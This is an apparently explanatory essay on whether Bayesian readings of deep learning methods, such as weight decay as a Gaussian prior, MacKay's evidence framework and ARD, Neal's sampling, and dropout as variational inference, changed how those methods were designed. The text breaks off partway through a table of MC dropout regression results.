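# Did Bayesian reinterpretations of deep learning methods change how those methods were designed?

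## What a Bayesian reading is and what would count as changing a method

Deep learning fits neural networks to data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Bayesian inference is a much older way of learning from data, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises those probabilities as observations come in. Researchers developed many standard deep learning methods by trial and error, and only later showed that these methods amount to Bayesian inference, exactly or approximately. A Bayesian reading is an explanation of this kind for a method already in use.

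The effect of Bayesian readings on design varied by method. Some readings led to new techniques or testable predictions, while others mostly redescribed what practitioners were already doing.

Some people in the field have long suspected that Bayesian reinterpretations only relabel methods that already work. Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher and a Bayesian, wrote in the 2017 blog post *Everything that Works Works Because it's Bayesian* that Bayesians have a "not-so-secret super-weapon": they take algorithms that work, reinterpret them as approximate inference and claim the credit. Huszár meant the post as a provocation and warned readers not to take it too seriously, but the reinterpretations it listed, including that of dropout, were real.

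### Training, and the methods in question

A network with weights $w$ turns an input $x$ into an output $f_w(x)$. To train it, one picks a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the output gets further from the right answer $y$, and adjusts the weights to bring down the total over the $n$ training examples:

$$L(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,f_w(x_i)\big).$$

The usual procedure is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights $w$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss $L$ fastest: $w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training ends with one setting of the weights, which is used for every prediction.

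The most important readings concern four variations on this procedure and one behaviour that nobody designed. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset, which makes each step noisy. An ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of a network, each trained from different random starting weights. In-context learning is a trained language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

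### Bayes' rule for a network

A Bayesian treatment puts a probability on every possible setting of the weights. The prior $p(w)$ is that distribution before the data $D$ come in. The likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the data. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over weights after the update. The denominator is the evidence, or marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to the training data, averaged over the prior on its weights. The evidence is the same for every $w$, so it doesn't affect how weight settings rank against each other, but it matters for comparing whole models.

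To predict the label $y^*$ of a new input $x^*$, a Bayesian does not choose a $w$ at all. The prediction is an average over every setting, with the posterior probabilities as the weights in the average. This is the posterior predictive:

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

Suppose only two settings fit the data, with posterior probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. For a new photograph, the first setting gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.2. The posterior predictive probability of "cat" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Using only the more probable setting would give 0.9.

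The main practical promise of the Bayesian approach is better calibration. A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies: of all the photographs it labels "cat" with 90% probability, about 90% should be cats. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that neural networks often combine high accuracy with poor calibration. In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wilson (2019) attributes overconfidence to training that picks one setting of the weights, as if a finite dataset had determined them. With enough data, the posterior narrows to a point, and averaging over it gives the same result as picking one setting. But networks usually have far more weights than the data can determine, so Wilson expects averaging to make a large difference to both their accuracy and their calibration.

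Nobody can compute the integral for a network of any substantial size. Trying ten values for each weight in a network of only 1,000 weights would take $10^{1000}$ evaluations. A grid would also mostly miss the settings that dominate the average, because they occupy vanishingly small regions of the space, as *Bayesian neural networks for predicting uncertainty in full-field material response* (2024) notes for networks with only hundreds of thousands of weights. *Variation Due to Regularization Tractably Recovers Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) points out that the evidence is out of reach and that, even with a usable posterior, the predictive integral does not simplify, because a network is such a complicated function of its weights. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still describes the posterior as intractable for all but the simplest networks.

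### Four ways around the integral

The cheapest way out is to give up on the average and look for the peak. The MAP estimate (maximum a posteriori) is the single weight setting with the highest posterior density:

$$\hat w_{\text{MAP}}=\arg\max_w\,\big[\log p(D\mid w)+\log p(w)\big].$$

Because the evidence has dropped out, we can use gradient descent, and the procedure is very nearly ordinary training. For a classifier, $-\log p(D\mid w)$ is the standard cross-entropy loss, and for regression with Gaussian noise it is the squared error up to a scale factor and a constant. The prior adds a penalty, which for a Gaussian prior is the penalty used in weight decay.

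Wilson calls MAP estimation "not at all Bayesian" because it relies on a single hypothesis, and Arbel and colleagues agree. A flat prior doesn't move the peak of the likelihood, but it can have a large effect on the average over hypotheses. A reading that stops at MAP only matches penalties to priors, while one that includes the average implies different predictions for new inputs, which researchers can test.

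Variational inference keeps a distribution but restricts its shape. One chooses a simple family, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and searches for the member $q$ closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)=\int q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w\mid D)}\,dw,$$

which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The formula contains the posterior, the very thing nobody has. A rearrangement of Bayes' rule gets around that:

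$$\log p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{variational lower bound}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big).$$

The left-hand side is fixed, so raising the lower bound must reduce the last term by the same amount. The bound involves only the likelihood and the prior. It rises when weights drawn from $q$ fit the data and falls as $q$ moves away from the prior. The simplifying assumption that weights are independent is likely to understate the uncertainty, according to Arbel and colleagues. Variational methods also tend to settle on one of the posterior's many peaks.

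The Laplace approximation starts from a network that somebody has already trained. It treats the posterior around the MAP estimate as a Gaussian and takes the width from the curvature at that point:

$$p(w\mid D)\approx\mathcal N\big(w;\,\hat w_{\text{MAP}},A^{-1}\big),\qquad A=-\nabla^2\log p(w\mid D)\Big|_{w=\hat w_{\text{MAP}}}.$$

The Gaussian is wide where the posterior is flat, because many settings of the weights do about equally well there, and it narrows as the posterior gets steeper and the data constrain the weights more. The matrix $A$ has an entry for every pair of weights, or $10^{12}$ entries for a network with a million weights, so practical versions keep only part of it. This method also covers only one peak of the posterior.

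Sampling makes the fewest assumptions about shape. An algorithm moves through the space of weights in such a way that, over a long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The prediction is then a plain average over $S$ of the settings it visited:

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p\big(y^*\mid x^*,w^{(s)}\big).$$

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a version of Markov chain Monte Carlo that uses gradients to make long moves. Given enough steps, it converges on the true posterior, so researchers use it as the reference for what the posterior looks like. It takes a great deal of computation, because each move needs gradients over the full dataset and the early part of every run is discarded.

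Sampling in general has become faster. In *Position*, a paper that argues for a return to sampling, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) report that sampling from a good starting point now takes roughly as long as the training before it. It used to take 10 or 100 times as long. Most of the networks in their survey have only millions of weights. The largest case samples 218 million of the 8 billion weights in a version of the language model Llama 3.

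### What a reading can lead to

A Bayesian reading matches a method to one of these pieces. On the usual accounts, weight decay is MAP estimation, dropout is variational inference, the noise in stochastic gradient descent makes it act as a sampler, and an ensemble is a rough sample average. A Bayesian reading of in-context learning matches it to the posterior predictive itself, with the average taken over hypotheses about the task rather than over weights.

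It is fairly easy to find a Bayesian derivation that matches a known algorithm. Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, derive one general update rule from a variational objective. The rule becomes gradient descent when $q$ is a Gaussian of fixed width and averages over $q$ are replaced with the value at its centre. Deriving Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, requires a Gaussian with a separate width for each weight and five further approximations, one of which adds a square root to match Adam's formula. When approximations can be chosen this freely, deriving a known algorithm is weak evidence that it works because it is Bayesian. Khan and Rue explicitly decline to make that claim.

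Their table of results also contains algorithms labelled "New", and the Bayesian reading did supply the designs for these. Removing the square root from Adam and using a different estimate of the curvature gives an optimiser called online Gauss–Newton. Restoring the average over $q$ gives a variational version, which is meant to supply uncertainty estimates as well.

So a reading can end in several ways, and a single reading can end in more than one of them:

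- Its authors obtain a new method from it (a derived technique), and practitioners adopt the method. This is the clearest kind of influence.
- They obtain a derived technique, but few people outside the original circle ever use it, or people use it for a while and then stop.
- The reading has a testable consequence that nobody knew when its authors proposed it (a novel prediction), and experiments bear it out.
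- It has a novel prediction and experiments contradict it. That is still worth more than no prediction, since it tells people where the analogy breaks.
- Neither a technique nor a prediction comes out of it. The reading reproduces known facts in Bayesian vocabulary, and is a restatement.

A restatement can be useful because it makes a method easier to teach or explains several unrelated tricks in a single account. But it can't have influenced the original design of a method that predates it.

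### Three checks on a claim of influence

Suppose a derived technique did catch on. The Bayesian reading may still not deserve the credit.

If engineers reached the same method by trial and error or from some other theory, the Bayesian reading was not necessary, although it may have sped things up or persuaded people to try the method. Comparing dates usually settles much of this question. Arbel and colleagues recount that the 2017 paper proposing deep ensembles for uncertainty estimation presented them as essentially non-Bayesian, and that other researchers recast them as Bayesian averaging afterwards, so the reading did not give rise to them.

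A technique derived from a Bayesian reading might improve results for reasons unrelated to a posterior, because it tends to bring extra noise, averaging or more settings to tune, and any of these might help on its own. Arbel and colleagues describe a 2016 method in which Neelakantan and colleagues added noise to the gradient updates, partly inspired by a Bayesian sampler, and got significantly better performance on unseen data. The sampling theory may explain the gain, but the noise might also just move the optimiser out of a bad region. To find out, one could remove the Bayesian ingredient while keeping everything else, for instance by using noise of a size or shape that the theory rules out, and check whether the gain remains.

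This check gets harder when people disagree about what the Bayesian ingredient is. Wilson holds that an accurate predictive distribution needs only weight settings that contribute a lot to the integral over weights, not samples from the posterior or a faithful approximation to it. By that standard, almost any average of good and varied networks counts as Bayesian. Sommer and Rügamer are stricter and accept an ensemble as a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. Under the looser standard, claims that credit Bayesian ideas are easy to make and hard to refute, so it matters a lot whether a reading's proponents can name a result that would have counted against it.

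One test is whether the gain survived a comparison with well-tuned baselines, and Bayesian deep learning was weak on this for years. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) points out that the field's standard benchmark, a set of small datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), had only 4 to 16 input variables, which encouraged work on tiny networks with one layer of 50 units. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is known not to scale to large datasets, but a benchmark this small could not show that.

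Comparisons can also mislead when methods use different amounts of computation. An ensemble requires several full training runs, and Wilson suggested that Bayesian methods which explore around a single solution might outperform it given equal computation. Sommer and Rügamer report running times. On one UCI task, an ensemble needed 35 members, and more time, to match a single sampling run, but the networks had only three layers of 16 units each. In a study they cite, sampling still outperformed an ensemble on an image classifier with 11 million weights, with 91% accuracy against 90% and a somewhat higher average log probability for the right answer.

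## 1987 to 1996: weight decay as a Gaussian prior

Weight decay was first used in neural networks as a practical trick. Geoffrey Hinton reported in 1987 that it helped a network generalise to data it had not been trained on. He also used it to make a network's weights easier to interpret, which had nothing to do with probability. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989) describes a small network that learned the relationships among 24 people in two family trees. Hinton trained it with weight decay, so only the error gradient kept a weight away from zero, and the weight's final size showed how much it helped to reduce the error. Hinton could see from a picture of the weights that one unit had learned to encode nationality and another generation.

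Few people had recognised the benefit for generalisation when Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, set out to explain it. Their explanation doesn't use Bayes' rule. They analysed a linear network that learns from the outputs of a "teacher", another network with fixed weights. If there are fewer examples than weights, many weight settings fit the examples perfectly and the data give no reason to prefer one of them. Decay removes whatever part of the weights the data leave undetermined, so training ends at the smallest setting that fits, and Krogh and Hertz showed that this is the best choice on average. Decay also helps when the training targets contain random errors, provided its strength is right. For a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$ added to half the summed squared error, the best strength is

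$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma^2}{\overline{u^2}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors in the targets and $\overline{u^2}$ is the mean squared weight of the teacher.

They then tried weight decay on NetTalk, a task of converting English spelling to sounds, with a network of about 8,400 weights and training sets of 400 to 5,000 words. Decay clearly reduced the squared error on new words, but it reduced the share of wrong sounds by less. The formula can't be used to choose a decay strength for such a task, because nobody knows the weights of the "teacher" behind English pronunciation. Krogh and Hertz tried three strengths between 0.00005 and 0.0001 and got basically the same curves.

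### From penalty to prior

Statisticians already had a Bayesian account of penalties like weight decay. David MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), calls the account well known and cites work from 1985. In *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting* (1990), Andreas Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman applied it to a different network penalty, which they had taken from information theory. They noted that this penalty amounts to an assumption about the prior distribution of the weights. Wray Buntine and Weigend published a Bayesian treatment of network training in 1991, and MacKay published one in 1992.

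For weight decay the derivation is short. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we take each weight to be an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Then

$$-\log p(w)=\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_j w_j^2+\text{constant}.$$

The MAP estimate minimises the total loss $L(w)$ plus this term. Software usually works with the loss averaged over the $n$ training examples, so we divide everything by $n$:

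$$\frac{1}{n}L(w)+\frac{1}{2s^2n}\sum_j w_j^2.$$

With $s=0.1$ and $n=50{,}000$, the coefficient is $1/(2\times0.01\times50{,}000)=0.001$. At a learning rate of 0.1, each gradient step multiplies every weight by 0.9998 before applying the gradient of the data loss.

The formula also implies that the coefficient should shrink as the dataset grows, because the prior doesn't change when more data arrive. With 100,000 examples, it should be 0.0005. Anyone who finds a good value on one dataset and then doubles the data should halve the coefficient.

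This prediction is not distinctively Bayesian, though. For squared error with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the prior gives a weight decay strength of $\sigma^2/s^2$ in Krogh and Hertz's convention, which equals their optimum if $s^2$ is the teacher's mean squared weight. They also found that the optimum for the summed loss does not depend on the training inputs, so their analysis gives the same halving once the loss is averaged. They had to treat the teacher's weights as random to get a single value, which is close to assuming a prior, but they did not need a posterior.

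Other theories led to the same penalty. *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition* (1991) treats weight decay as a way to limit a classifier's capacity, roughly the variety of labellings it could fit. Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), derive it from the number of bits needed to transmit the weights and the network's errors to someone who has only the inputs. Because several theories lead to the same penalty, the success of weight decay is weak evidence for any one of them.

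*Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights* (Wolpert, 1993) also raised a technical objection to the match with MAP, pointing out that the most probable weights need not give the most probable function. Many weight settings can produce the same function, and the peak of a density moves when the coordinates change. Finding the most probable function requires adding a correction term to the loss, and Wolpert showed that this term favours functions with short descriptions, including some that ignore part of the input.

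### Setting the strength without a validation set

MacKay did not think the prior was much of a discovery either, and wrote after deriving it in a later paper that "this interpretation adds little new at this stage". MacKay was more interested in the next step, inferring the strength of the decay from the training data. The usual method was (and is) to try several strengths and keep the one with the lowest error on a validation set of examples held out of training. MacKay's alternative, the evidence framework, adapted methods that Stephen Gull and John Skilling had developed for image reconstruction.

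The idea is to treat each decay strength as a separate model and compare the models by their evidence, $p(D)$. For a model with one weight, a sharply peaked posterior and a flat prior, the evidence is roughly the height of the peak times its relative width:

$$p(D)\approx p(D\mid\hat w)\times\frac{\Delta w}{\Delta_0 w}.$$

Here $\Delta_0 w$ is the range of values the prior allowed and $\Delta w$ is the range that remains plausible after seeing the data. The ratio $\Delta w / \Delta_0 w$ is the Occam factor. If the prior allowed a range of 10 and the data narrow it to 0.1, the factor is 0.01, so including this weight is justified only if it makes the data more than 100 times as probable. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible datasets, which leaves less for the one that occurred, so no separate penalty for complexity is needed. The factor is larger when $\Delta w$ is wide,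 so it also favours solutions that don't need finely tuned weights. Researchers later used this to explain why flat minima of the loss generalise well.

For a network with $k$ weights, write $\alpha=1/s^2$ for the strength of the prior. The Laplace approximation then gives

$$\log p(D\mid\alpha)\approx-L(\hat w)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_j\hat w_j^2+\frac{k}{2}\log\alpha-\frac12\log\det A,$$

where $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss plus $\alpha$ on the diagonal. The first term is the fit to the data and the rest is the logarithm of the Occam factor. A very large $\alpha$ flattens the network's function and ruins the fit. A very small one leaves a huge range of prior possibilities, and the Occam factor punishes that.

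Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives a condition that is easy to interpret. Let $h_1,\dots,h_k$ be the curvatures of the loss along its principal directions in weight space. Then the best $\alpha$ satisfies

$$\alpha=\frac{\gamma}{\sum_j\hat w_j^2},\qquad \gamma=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{h_j}{h_j+\alpha}.$$

MacKay calls $\gamma$ the number of well-determined parameters. Each direction adds nearly 1 to $\gamma$ if the data determine it and nearly 0 if only the prior does. With $\alpha=1$ and curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01, the three terms are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, so $\gamma$ is about 1.5. The condition sets the prior variance $1/\alpha$ to the sum of the squared weights divided by $\gamma$, rather than by the total number of weights.

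In practice, one starts with a guess for $\alpha$, trains for a while, computes $\gamma$ from the curvature, resets $\alpha$ with the formula and continues training. One updates the noise variance in a similar way, setting it to the summed squared error divided by $n-\gamma$. This is the usual correction of dividing by $n-1$ when estimating a variance, but with $\gamma$ fitted parameters instead of one.

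MacKay demonstrated the method on a noisy curve, using a model with 60 fixed basis functions. The evidence peaked at $\alpha=2.5$, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 5.0. Two test sets, each more than twice the size of the training data, identified the best $\alpha$ less clearly, because their error curves had shallow minima in different places. So on a small problem, the evidence could be a better guide to $\alpha$ than held-out data, and all the data could be used for training.

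A strict Bayesian would average over $\alpha$ rather than choose a value. MacKay admitted that he was at first uneasy about picking a prior after seeing the data, but argued that using the best $\alpha$ approximates this average well when the evidence has a sharp peak. Thodberg noted in 1993 that Buntine and Weigend did average over $\alpha$. With a flat prior on $\log\alpha$, averaging turns the penalty into $\tfrac{k}{2}\log\sum_j w_j^2$, which acts like a decay strength of $k/\sum_j w_j^2$. This is MacKay's formula with all $k$ weights counted as well determined, so it shrinks the weights too much when the data determine only a few of them.

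### The robot arm

The evidence framework's best result looked at first like a failure. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) trained networks to predict a robot arm's position from its joint angles, and compared the evidence for each network with its test error. If the assumptions were sound, networks with higher evidence should have had lower test error. The match was poor when all the weights shared one decay constant.

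MacKay concluded that the prior was wrong. A single decay constant assumes that all weights have the same typical size, but the size of the weights out of the inputs depends on the units of the inputs, and the size of the weights into the outputs depends on the units of the outputs. If an input angle is measured in degrees instead of radians, the first group has to shrink by a factor of about 57, but not the second. MacKay gave each group its own decay constant, and the evidence then tracked test error well.

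Here the Bayesian reading did change a design. Someone who thought of decay as a way to keep weights small had no particular reason to expect a single constant to be wrong, whereas the prior made the assumption behind using one explicit. MacKay still needed test data to notice the problem, so even here the evidence did not replace held-out examples.

### Automatic relevance determination

Using a validation set to compare every combination of five values for 28 decay constants would take $5^{28}$ training runs. The evidence has a gradient with respect to every constant, so they can all be adjusted at once. MacKay and Radford Neal used this to build automatic relevance determination (ARD), which gives each input variable its own decay constant. If an input is useless, its inferred constant becomes large and its weights shrink almost to zero. Ordinary weight decay cannot do this, because chance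 correlations in a finite dataset keep the weights of useless inputs away from zero.

ARD soon had a public test in a 1993 competition run by the American Society of Heating, Refrigeration and Air Conditioning Engineers. Entrants predicted a building's energy use from the weather and, in a second part, the output of a sun-tracking sensor. *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* describes MacKay's winning entry. His networks for the building had only 4 to 8 hidden units but took many inputs derived from the weather and the calendar, and ARD adjusted 28 constants during training. For the sensor, ARD correctly identified past weather and the day of the week as irrelevant, and MacKay dropped those inputs before he worked out the physical reason.

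MacKay also further trained the networks from the building task with ARD switched off, leaving three ordinary decay constants. The scores below are test errors as a percentage of the mean.

| Target | ARD | ARD off | Runner-up | Median entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10.3 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 16.9 |
| Cooling water | 13.0 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 14.8 |
| Heating water | 15.2 | 14.2 | 30.6 | 31.0 |
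| Sun-tracking sensor | 3.20 | – | 2.75 | 6.19 |

Nearly all of the winning margin came from the heating water predictions, where the networks did slightly better without ARD. So the test scores are weak evidence that the ARD prior won the competition. But the comparison favors the networks with ARD switched off, because they started from weights already trained with ARD. On validation data, switching ARD off usually raised the error, by 5% to 30%. MacKay suggested that ARD may have helped most by guiding the choice of which inputs to include, particularly long averages of past weather.

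The entry was also not purely Bayesian, despite its name. Computing the evidence for whole networks "proved problematic", so MacKay ranked them by validation error. He then averaged the predictions of the best networks, and the average beat every individual network on the validation data. He meant the average to imitate a posterior predictive, but he used validation error to choose how many networks to include.

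ARD is still used, mostly outside deep learning. The Python library scikit-learn includes a version for linear regression, and Gaussian process software routinely fits a separate scale for each input.

### Neal: sampling and infinite networks

Neal thought it was a mistake to save computation by approximating only one peak of the posterior. Neal (1992), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, blamed overfitting on the search for a single best weight setting, and instead averaged many networks sampled from the posterior by simulating a physical system. This brought Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, then called hybrid Monte Carlo, to neural networks. Rasmussen (1996), in *A practical Monte Carlo implementation of Bayesian learning*, reported that such methods outperformed other leading approaches on five real tasks with limited data, using reasonably little computer time.

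In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996), Neal also asked what a Gaussian prior on weights implies about the functions a network computes. Take a network with one layer of $H$ hidden units whose output is $\sum_{j=1}^{H}v_jg_j(x)$, where $g_j(x)$ is the activity of unit $j$. Under the prior, this is a sum of $H$ independent random terms. If every $v_j$ has the same variance regardless of $H$, the typical size of the output grows without limit as $H$ grows. If the variance is $s^2/H$ instead, the typical size stays bounded, and by the central limit theorem the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. The prior over functions then converges to a Gaussian process, which one can work with directly, without reference to the weights.

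It follows that designers should set the decay coefficient for the output weights to $H/(2s^2n)$, doubling it when the width doubles. It also follows that a Bayesian has no reason to keep a network small just because the dataset is small, as long as the prior scales properly. This contradicted the common belief at the time that large networks must overfit.

### Why tuning went back to validation data

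The amount of computation was a large part of the reason. MacKay computed and inverted the matrix $A$ explicitly, which was quick for a few hundred weights. Inverting it for a network with 25 million weights takes on the order of $10^{22}$ operations, whereas validation only requires more training runs.

The main argument against using validation data to set the decay strength also lost its force as datasets grew. MacKay had warned that test data may be unreliable for this purpose "unless large quantities of data are available". With a million examples, researchers could hold out 5,000 and still train on 99.5% of the data.

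Even researchers who liked the theory preferred simpler ways to set the strength of weight decay. Hinton and van Camp observed that only the ratio of two variances matters for ordinary weight decay, and recommended choosing it by performance on a validation set instead of guessing. Rögnvaldsson (1998), in *A simple trick for estimating the weight decay parameter*, proposed a shortcut that involves no posterior. The method stops training early, usually when validation error begins to rise, and divides the length of the gradient at that point by twice the length of the weight vector. At a minimum of the penalised loss the gradient and the decay must cancel, so this ratio is the strength that would hold the weights near the stopping point.

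### Later revivals

Researchers returned to the evidence framework once they found ways to handle the curvature with less computation. In *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) kept only part of the curvature matrix and adjusted the prior during training, much as MacKay had done. They found that this could improve generalisation without any validation data.

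Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, worked at a larger scale. The thesis replaces the trained network with a linear approximation around its final weights and draws posterior samples by stochastic gradient descent, which avoids inverting the matrix. Antorán Cabiscol applied this to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million weights, and its 1.2 million training images, without assuming that any weights are independent. This required fixing several conflicts between the evidence calculation and modern practice, such as early stopping and layers that normalise their inputs. Antorán Cabiscol calls rebuilding deep learning around Bayesian inference "a lost cause". The method adds uncertainty estimates to an already trained network without changing the original training recipe.

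Faster computation would not fix a different problem, which is that the evidence can favour the wrong model. By the rules of probability, the log evidence is a sum of predictions made one example at a time:

$$\log p(D)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(d_i\mid d_1,\dots,d_{i-1}).$$

The early terms measure how well the model predicts when it has seen almost no data. A model with a vague prior does badly on them even if it would predict very well after seeing all the data, which is what users care about. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that evidence and generalisation can be negatively correlated, and that choosing settings by the evidence can cause both underfitting and overfitting. The paper's partial remedy is to drop the early terms and score only the later examples, given the earlier ones, which is very close to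 using a validation set.

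## 2012 to 2016: dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

Weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero, often failed to stop large networks from overfitting small datasets. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) proposed dropout, which they called a much better regulariser than weight decay. Each time the network processes a training example, dropout switches off each hidden unit with probability 0.5. At test time, all hidden units are on, and their outgoing weights are halved because about twice as many units are active as during training.

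Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout mainly to prevent co-adaptation, where a unit is useful only alongside particular other units. Such combinations tend to fit chance patterns in the training set. Dropout randomly removes units during training, so each unit has to learn something useful without relying on particular others. They compared this to a theory that sexual reproduction breaks up sets of genes that work only together.

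They also saw dropout as a way to average many networks with little computation. A layer of $N$ units contains $2^N$ possible subnetworks, all sharing the same weights, and training uses a random one for each example. For a classifier with one hidden layer, the network with halved weights gives exactly the rescaled geometric mean of the probabilities from all $2^N$ subnetworks.

Dropout substantially reduced errors in image recognition. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the best published result for a standard network without extra tricks was 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Dropout reduced that to about 130, and to about 110 when it also removed 20% of the input pixels. On ImageNet images of 1,000 kinds of object, dropout in one layer reduced the error rate from 48.6% to 42.4%.

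Hinton and colleagues knew Bayesian model averaging well, but saw it as a more computationally demanding alternative to dropout. They cited Neal's book, thanked him for discussions, and described dropout as "considerably simpler to implement" than the Bayesian method. Unlike Bayesian averaging, dropout weights all its subnetworks equally, whatever their posterior probabilities.

### From random masks to a posterior

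Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that people training with dropout were already doing variational inference. They credited two earlier papers, from 2013 and 2014, with starting the Bayesian study of dropout. They gave the derivation in an appendix of the same title (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015). They presented dropout as an approximation to a deep Gaussian process, a stack of the Gaussian processes that Neal had obtained from infinitely wide networks. But the appendix notes that the argument also works for an ordinary network with a prior on its weights, and that version is easier to follow.

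Variational inference needs a family of distributions $q$ over the weights. Gal and Ghahramani chose one that imitates dropout. Let $m_j$ be the vector of weights leaving unit $j$. A draw from $q$ either keeps the whole vector or sets it to zero:

$$w_j=z_j\,m_j,\qquad z_j=\begin{cases}1&\text{with probability } r\\0&\text{with probability } 1-r.\end{cases}$$

The zeros and ones make up the mask. Training adjusts the vectors $m_j$, while the user fixes the probability $r$ of keeping a unit. We now want the member of this family that maximises the variational lower bound, or equivalently minimises

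$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The first term is an average over every possible mask, and there are far too many masks to compute it exactly. A standard remedy is to estimate the average for each training example from a single random draw. For the $i$th example, we draw one mask, get the weights $\hat w_i$, and use the loss $-\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\hat w_i)$. Dropout does exactly this at each training step. The estimate is noisy but right on average, so gradient descent can use it.

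That leaves the KL term. If the prior is a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, it penalises the expected squared size of the weights. A weight vector survives with probability $r$, so its expected squared length is $r\lVert m_j\rVert^2$. The other part of the KL term is nearly constant when the layers are large, and we can ignore it. For a classifier, dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i,f_{\hat w_i}(x_i)\big)+\frac{r}{2s^2n}\sum_j\lVert m_j\rVert^2.$$

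This is dropout plus weight decay. The weight decay coefficient is the one from the MAP account multiplied by $r$, the fraction of units kept. With $s=0.1$, $n=50{,}000$ and $r=0.5$, it falls from 0.001 to 0.0005. Someone who already used both methods could keep the training code unchanged and call the result an approximate posterior.

Gal and Ghahramani stressed that their result covers dropout exactly as people use it in practice. But the result requires weight decay, and Hinton and colleagues had used none on MNIST, instead capping the length of each unit's incoming weight vector. That rule has no counterpart in the derivation. The result matches the later practice of combining dropout with weight decay.

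### MC dropout

If the masks are samples from an approximate posterior, it makes no sense to switch them off at test time. Gal and Ghahramani proposed to leave dropout on, run the same input through the network $T$ times with fresh masks, and average the outputs. They called this Monte Carlo dropout, or MC dropout. For regression with noise of variance $1/\tau$, the prediction and its variance are

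$$\bar y=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_{\hat w_t}(x^*),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(y^*)\approx\frac1\tau+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_{\hat w_t}(x^*)^2-\bar y^{\,2}.$$

The new idea was to use the spread of the outputs across masks as a measure of uncertainty. Hinton and colleagues had already averaged over masks, and reported that their halved network performed about as well as an average over many dropout networks. Measuring the spread requires no extra weights, and ten passes can be enough for a reasonable estimate. It also works without retraining on any network already trained with dropout, which probably explains much of its appeal.

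The paper illustrates the idea with a digit classifier and a picture of a "1" that is gradually rotated. The network labels the picture a "5" at two of the intermediate angles. Its outputs for these images vary very widely across 100 passes, even though a single pass can give "5" a high probability. A user could send such cases to a human.

The Bayesian account also implied that networks should use dropout before every layer of weights. Practitioners used it only near the end of image networks because it tended to hurt performance after convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. Gal and Ghahramani reported that dropout in every layer did much better on some networks when they averaged predictions over masks at test time. They also used the account to derive new forms of dropout, including one for recurrent networks.

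### The first results

Gal and Ghahramani used ten regression datasets, most of them small, to compare MC dropout with an older variational method and probabilistic backpropagation, a Bayesian training method from 2015. The figures below are root mean squared errors on test data, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Variational method | Probabilistic backpropagation | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 |
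| Concrete strength | 7.19 | 5.67 | 5.23 |
| Protein structure | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 |

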